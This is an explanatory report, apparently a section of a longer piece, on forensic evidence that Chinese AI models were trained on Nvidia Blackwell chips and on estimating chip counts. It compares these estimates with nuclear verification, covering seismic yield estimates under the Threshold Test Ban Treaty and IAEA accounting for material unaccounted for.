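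The only other hardware DePue identified that could leave the same pattern is AMD's MI300X, which an operator can configure to use only 148 or 152 of its processing units. Nvidia and AMD chips differ slightly in how they do one of the calculations, and Owen reports that this difference mattered for 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of them and AMD's in none. The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for those, because a company would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way, and the MI300X is also restricted from export to China.

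The method cannot settle the early 2025 argument over which Hopper chips DeepSeek used. DeepSeek-V3 matches Hopper, but the H100, H200 and H800 all have 132 active SMs, so they leave the same pattern. DeepSeek is the only source for the claim that it used H800s.

### From chip type to chip count

Unemployment Labs also used the usual calculation to estimate how many Blackwell chips each run needed. It assumed 35% utilisation and a run of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first two columns of figures below show its results.

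| Model | Best estimate | Range | Error factor | Confidence if compute is known | Confidence if compute has an error factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | 4.2 | 99% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | 2.8 | 95% | 78% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | 2.8 | 95% | 78% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | 3.2 | 97% | 82% |
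| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | 4.0 | 99% | 90% |

The error factor is the square root of the ratio of the range's upper end to its lower end. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that is √(6,000 / 750), or about 2.8.

The last two columns give the confidence level for ranges of this width, using the same spreads for precision, utilisation and duration as in the running example. Together, these three inputs have a standard deviation of 0.525 on the logarithmic scale. The logarithm of 2.8 is 1.04, or 1.98 standard deviations, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within that distance of its mean. If compute also has an error factor of 3, the standard deviation rises to 0.850 and the same range covers 78%.

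DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 have equally wide ranges, but the one for DeepSeek-V4-Pro probably deserves more confidence. According to Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints*, DeepSeek disclosed its token counts, while DePue had to estimate those of the other companies. The 95% figure is therefore about right for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For Kimi K3, the figure depends on how accurate the token estimate is, and 78% may be more accurate.

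DeepSeek-V3 provides a check on the method because its chip count is public. Unemployment Labs reports that the same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, against the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This result depends on the assumed length of the run. At 35% of the BF16 peak, an H800 performs 3.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 110,000 chip-days. An estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips therefore requires a run of 44 to 55 days. A run of two to three months, the assumption for most of the newer models, would have needed only 1,200 to 1,800 chips. The check supports the arithmetic and the 35% figure, but provides little evidence of how well anyone can guess the length of an undisclosed run.

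Running the calculation backwards for DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives roughly 1.0 to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if the 35% refers to the 16-bit peak, as it evidently did for DeepSeek-V3. That is three to four times DeepSeek-V3's total and close to the total in the running example.

An error in the 35% would push all five estimates in the same direction. The figure is plausible for 8-bit training, because Nvidia's 8-bit benchmark of DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s reached the equivalent of 42% of the 16-bit peak. But if the developers trained in BF16 and reached only the 23% that Nvidia reported for its smaller Cosmos 3 model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have needed 3,000 to 3,800 chips and Kimi K3 would have needed 3,000 to 4,600.

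Antipov gives higher figures than the table: about 3,000 chips for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 4,500 for Kimi K3 and 12,000 for the five runs together (range 7,000 to 22,000). The table's best estimates total 6,600 to 9,250. Unemployment Labs may have revised its numbers. The ranges are wide enough that the two versions are compatible, and DePue has acknowledged having little confidence in the counts.

### When the declared stock is zero

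Suppose a company declares 5,000 H800s and no Blackwell chips, then releases a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At 35% utilisation in BF16, about 3,900 H800s could have trained it in 85 days, so the compute estimate is consistent with the declared stock. But if the weights match a GB200, the company seems to have used Blackwell chips, which it said it did not have.

No threshold is needed in this case, because even one chip would contradict a declared stock of zero. Errors in the estimates of compute, utilisation and duration don't matter, and there is no risk that an unusually long run will make a small company look guilty.

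Export rules already create something close to a declared stock of zero. Unemployment Labs notes that nobody has reported a US licence to ship these Blackwell chips to China, so on paper Chinese companies should have none there. Against a declaration of zero, the trace is useful even though it doesn't show how many chips were used. A company could in principle have rented a single Blackwell server, created the starting values on it and done the rest elsewhere, so the ranges in the table apply only if we assume that the same type of chip also did the training.

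Inherited weights could lead to a false accusation, because a company that continues training somebody else's published model also inherits traces of the chip it was trained on. The traces can be mixed, as in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, which is built on the company's Hopper-era weights but has a small part that matches the B200 or B300.

A violator can evade this method much more easily than a compute estimate. Generating the starting values on a permitted chip and then moving them to the hidden cluster should be enough, and adds almost nothing to the work of training. So neither a Hopper trace nor the lack of one shows that a company complied. DePue found no Nvidia pattern in Meituan's LongCat-2.0, for example, and Meituan says it used other specialised AI chips. The method also requires published weights, so it cannot be used on models that a company offers only as an online service. It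 may work best on models released before anyone knew about it.

### What the trace does not settle

PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) quotes a post on X in which DePue announced "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had built their newest models on Blackwell. DePue's own report presents the pattern as evidence, but not proof, that Blackwell chips did the training. That inference is reasonable because training software normally creates the starting values on the cluster that is about to use them, although a developer can switch clusters partway through.

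The distinction may matter for Kimi K3. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports the US government's claim that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and also rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models. If the claim is true, one set of chips could have created K3's starting values and another could have done most of the training, and the trace would look the same.

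The chips may have been outside China. In China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), the investor Stephen Wu notes that US export controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", so a customer in Shenzhen can legally use chips in Malaysia remotely. White House adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot got access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. In *Забороненічіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, Сизов (2026) cautions that the findings do not mean the companies broke export law or trained the models entirely on these chips.

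A company that rented GB200s abroad could therefore truthfully declare none, if the declaration covers only chips that it owns.

### Replies and other evidence

None of the four companies appears to have replied publicly to the November report, and no named outside expert appears to have published an assessment of the method. Antipov noted four days after publication that not all the findings had been independently confirmed. DePue has put the checking code and samples of the weights online, so others can repeat at least some of the tests.

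DeepSeek and Nvidia had faced an earlier allegation in December 2025, when the technology outlet The Information reported that DeepSeek was building its new model with thousands of smuggled chips. DeepSeek did not answer a request for comment. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched". A year later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in the US Senate about smuggling and remote access. Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips reaching China despite US export bans, and how?* (2026) treats his testimony as an admission that the chips were still reaching China. Before DePue's report came out, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, had told AFP that Chinese companies were still training models on advanced Nvidia chips, either smuggled or rented abroad.

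Trade statistics provide evidence about the whole fleet, which neither the trace nor a compute estimate can measure. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. The gap arises partly because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, but units from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, which Nanos and colleagues consider far too expensive for anything but AI servers.

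From this and private data, they conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Scher and Thiergart's figure for H100s implies 1.2 kilowatts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.25 million chips, or fewer if many are Blackwells, which use more power. The five runs in the table would have used about 1% of those chips.

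## What nuclear verification learned about uncertain estimates

Governments have long judged compliance with nuclear agreements from uncertain measurements, though no state has yet accused another of breaking an agreement because of an estimated chip count. In the 1980s the United States used seismic waves to argue that the Soviet Union was testing bombs more powerful than an agreed limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, regularly has to decide whether an apparent shortage of plutonium or uranium is a measurement error or a sign that a state has taken some.

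### Estimating the size of an explosion

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, more than ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries considered themselves bound by it, although the US Senate did not approve it until 1990. For most of that time, the United States had to estimate Soviet yields from distant seismic stations. According to the conference paper *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, explosions this large were easy to detect and identify, but estimating their yield was "remarkably contentious".

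The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, gives the general formula:

M = A + B log Y + bias correction

Seismologists estimate the yield of a nuclear explosion from the equation M = A + B log Y, where M is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10. They find the constants A and B from explosions of known yield, then measure M for an unknown explosion and solve for Y. The United States kept its constants secret, but 0.8 is a typical published value for B. With that value, an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of 1.33.

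Magnitudes from individual seismic stations typically had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4. Correcting for the rock under each station reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.15, and averaging over many stations reduced it further. The US government put the remaining uncertainty in Soviet yields at a factor of two. Seismologists quote a 95% range, so this is an error factor of 1.8 for the 90% range used for chip counts. Even the best-informed chip count in the running example had an error factor of 4.

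### Different rock under the Soviet site

The known yields came mostly from American tests, so the formula was calibrated for Nevada. The rock deep beneath the Nevada site is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy in seismic waves. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lies on older, colder rock that transmits them strongly. The magnitude measured from waves travelling through the Earth's interior was therefore about 0.3 to 0.4 units higher for an explosion at the Soviet site than for an equally powerful one in Nevada.

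If B is 0.8, ignoring a difference of 0.35 makes the estimated yield 2.7 times too large, so a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would look like one of about 410 kilotons.

Everyone knew that the formula needed a correction, but they disagreed about its size. The evidence was mostly indirect, such as comparisons between waves that passed through the deep rock and waves that travelled along the surface and largely avoided it. Over about a decade, government-supported panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the government increased it several times. With B at 0.8, each increase of 0.1 in the correction lowered the estimated yields of all Soviet tests by a quarter.

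### The accusation and the objections

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation of legal obligations" under the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) had already referred to Soviet violations without the word "likely".

The Office of Technology Assessment found this evidence unconvincing. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 could have central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. All the Soviet estimates were within the 90% range expected for tests of 150 kilotons or less.

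The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues estimated the yields of the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986, using a bias correction of 0.35. The estimates ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. Including surface waves where possible lowered the average to 150. If they had used a correction of 0.25 and set B to 0.8, the 153-kiloton average would have been about 200, and the same measurements would have looked like strong evidence of cheating.

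Supporters of the accusation also pointed out that the largest Soviet explosions in Kazakhstan had grown markedly about two years after the treaty. They assumed that the earlier tests had been at the limit, so the later ones had to be above it. But the Soviet Union might have tested below the limit at first, or moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site. Some people speculated that the increase coincided with a change in the official American method.

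If a country tests at the 150-kiloton limit, some tests will appear to violate it, because random error alone will put about half the estimates above the limit. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 20 such tests will appear to be 225 kilotons or more.

The Office of Technology Assessment compares this to a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, where police ignore a reading of 58.7 but issue a ticket above 65. By that standard, an estimate would have to reach about 180 to 190 kilotons before anyone concluded that a violation was likely. How well this protects an honest country depends on the accuracy of the method:

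| Seismologists' uncertainty factor | Tests at exactly 150 kilotons that appear to exceed 185 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 1.5 | 16% |
| 1.3 | 6% |

Bomb designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Either side could still ask for consultations about them.

The US Defense Department emphasised the opposite risk, that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. The chance that a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less is below 1 in 40. The Office of Technology Assessment puts the chance of this happening three times in a row at roughly 1 in 64,000, but that assumes the errors are independent. If the bias correction were too large, it would make all three tests look smaller, and a country that knew this could take advantage of it.

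The required accuracy also changed during the dispute. In 1974 officials considered a factor of two adequate. By the late 1980s the standard was a factor of 1.3, which matched the stated accuracy of CORRTEX, an on-site method the administration wanted to use. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, describes remote seismic estimates as too inaccurate for effective verification. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that the standard should depend on how dangerous a violation would be, not on the accuracy of a politically attractive system.

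### Calibrating the test sites

CORRTEX measures a bomb's yield using an electrical cable in a nearby hole, typically about ten metres away for a 150-kiloton test. The shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable. The rate at which the cable shortens gives the speed of the shock wave, from which engineers calculate the yield. This method requires foreign staff and equipment at every test. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested using CORRTEX for a few explosions to calibrate the seismic method, which could then reach the same accuracy from a distance.

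The Soviet Union proposed such a calibration in July 1987, and American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites in January 1988 to prepare. The joint experiment took place that year, with explosions in Nevada in August and Kazakhstan in September. Since the rock stays the same, a calibration can improve estimates of past tests as well as future ones.

According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990. The Senate unanimously consented to ratification that September, ending a debate that van der Vink and Paine say had lasted nearly a decade.

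### Can chip estimates be calibrated too?

A training run with published compute could serve the same purpose as an explosion of known yield. An analyst could compare the published figure with an estimate from benchmark scores and use the difference to correct estimates for similar models. But the correction would soon be out of date. If training methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a benchmark curve would be off by a factor of 2.7 in less than seven months, which is as large as the error from ignoring the difference between Nevada and Kazakhstan.

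The correction might not work for another company either, because companies differ in their data and training methods. Similarly, seismologists need separate calibrations for areas with different geology. Some parts of the chip calculation are more stable. The arithmetic needed per parameter and token does not change every few months, and a measured utilisation remains useful for similar models on the same chips and software.

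An inspector would also need to check the published figure. The original test ban protocol called for each side to report the yields of two calibration explosions from each geologically distinct area, but did not provide for the other side to verify them, so many experts doubted that the reports would be worth much. CORRTEX solved that problem by measuring the yield independently. Similarly, inspectors could observe an AI training run and count the chips themselves.

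Combining several methods would help chip analysts less than it helped seismologists. In Nevada, three kinds of seismic measurement had uncertainty factors of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13. A weighted average of the three reduced the factor to 1.33 because their random errors were independent. Estimates of training compute from loss and from benchmark scores have correlated errors, because better training methods make both estimates too high.

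The comparison with American tests is easier to apply to AI chips. Before accusing a company, an inspector could apply the same method to developers whose chip counts are known. If the estimates exceed those known counts as often as they exceed the company's declared count, a high estimate for the company is poor evidence of hidden chips.

Developers have more ways to influence an estimate than bomb testers had. A country could muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but the Office of Technology Assessment did not consider such evasion credible above 10 kilotons. A developer can reduce the number of chips it needs by training for longer.

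### Material unaccounted for

The IAEA compares a nuclear plant's records with the material actually there. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) calls the difference *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

MUF = starting stock + additions − removals − final stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg. According to its records, 110 kg should remain. If the operator finds 104 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 6 kg.

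At a reactor, where the fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. A plant that handles nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas normally has some MUF, because measurements are imperfect and material remains in pipes and filters. MUF can also be negative, when the operator finds more material than the records show.

To judge whether a difference is suspicious, inspectors need its standard deviation, σMUF, which they calculate by combining the uncertainties in all four quantities. The expected σMUF is 0.2% of the material for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for separating plutonium from used fuel (reprocessing), and 25% for separately stored waste.

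A 1% measurement error can amount to a lot of plutonium. The IAEA uses 8 kg as a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. If σMUF is 1% of the 800 kg the plant received, it is also 8 kg. The missing 6 kg is then well within the normal error, even though it is three quarters of a significant quantity.

### False alarms and missed diversions

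The IAEA tests the assumption that no material has been lost, and typically rejects it if the MUF is more than two or three standard deviations from zero, depending on how many false alarms the agency will accept. The glossary gives 1% as an example of a suitable false-alarm probability. If inspectors test only for losses, that probability sets the alarm threshold at 2.33 standard deviations, or about 19 kg for the plant in the example.

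The chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg then depends heavily on the size of the plant:

| Plutonium handled between stocktakes | σMUF at 1% | Chance of an alarm if 8 kg is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 2 kg | 95% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 9% |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 1.3% |

At the largest plant, an alarm is barely more likely when 8 kg is missing than when nothing is missing. A state could therefore take material without falsifying its stock records and hope that inspectors would attribute the loss to measurement error. The IAEA calls this *diversion into MUF*.

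Inspectors also add up the MUF over several periods. If a state took 8 kg from the 800 kg plant in each of nine periods, the total loss would be 72 kg. If the measurement errors were independent, the standard deviation of the total would be only 24 kg, and the chance of an alarm would rise to 75%, but by then the state would have nine significant quantities. A constant measurement bias of 8 kg per period would produce the same total without any diversion.

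A state could instead remove material and leave the records unchanged, so that they list plutonium that is no longer there. To detect this, inspectors measure a random sample of containers. The IAEA's usual low, medium and high verification levels are 20%, 50% and 90%. The number to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

where N is the number of containers, β the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and d the smallest number of containers that the state would have to tamper with. If 100 containers hold 2 kg each, a state would have to empty at least four to obtain 8 kg. Inspectors would then have to check 6, 16 or 44 containers for the three levels. These percentages assume that inspectors always recognise a container that someone has tampered with.

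### What happens after an alarm

If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 100 independent tests of plants where no material has been diverted have a 63% chance of producing at least one. An alarm therefore starts an investigation but does not establish that the state has broken its agreement.

The IAEA classifies a significant difference in a plant's stock as a possible anomaly and investigates it. The cause may be innocent, such as an accounting mistake or plutonium left in the equipment. If nobody can explain the difference, the IAEA may conclude that declared material is missing.

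Under the usual agreements, the IAEA sends the state a preliminary statement, normally within 60 days of an inspection, listing any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved. A later statement gives the IAEA's technical conclusions and the amount of material unaccounted for (MUF). Cases of possible non-compliance go to the Board of Governors, which represents member states and can decide what action to take.

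In nuclear verification, refusing to give inspectors information or access they are entitled to can itself count as an anomaly. An agreement on AI chips could include a similar rule, but only if it gave inspectors a right to see training logs.

### Applying the IAEA's methods to chips

An inspector of AI chips could choose a false-alarm probability in advance, as the IAEA does, but much larger violations would go undetected at the same probability. If the compute error factor is 3 and the false-alarm probability is 1%, the inspector could raise an alarm only when the estimate is at least about seven times the declared stock. To have a 90% chance of being detected, a training run would have to require about 21 times the declared stock. With a compute error factor of 10, these multiples rise to about 32 and 220.

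The IAEA can work with much smaller differences because inspectors weigh and analyse the material itself. They have also compared their measurements with those of plant operators over many inspections to estimate how large the errors usually are. Nobody has a comparable record for chip estimates. An inspectorate could start one by estimating the chips used in each training run before asking the developer for the true number.

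Poor measurements make diversion easier to hide, so the IAEA compares each plant's σMUF (the standard deviation of its material unaccounted for) with international standards for that type of plant. An agreement on chips could similarly require developers to give inspectors enough information to estimate the number of chips used to within a specified factor.

Counting declared chips would be much easier than estimating how many a model's training required. Chips have serial numbers, so the records and the stock should match exactly, as they should for fuel assemblies. Inspectors could also use the IAEA's sampling formula to decide how many chips to check. If 100 of 10,000 declared chips were missing, checking 228 at random would give a 90% chance of discovering that at least one was missing.

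A perfect count of the declared chips would still miss a data centre that nobody had declared. After the IAEA discovered undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states, it began in the 1990s to pay more attention to each state's nuclear programme as a whole. It now considers trade records, satellite images, scientific publications and environmental samples alongside its measurements at declared plants. Inspectors could similarly use a chip estimate from a released model to decide where to look for undeclared chips.
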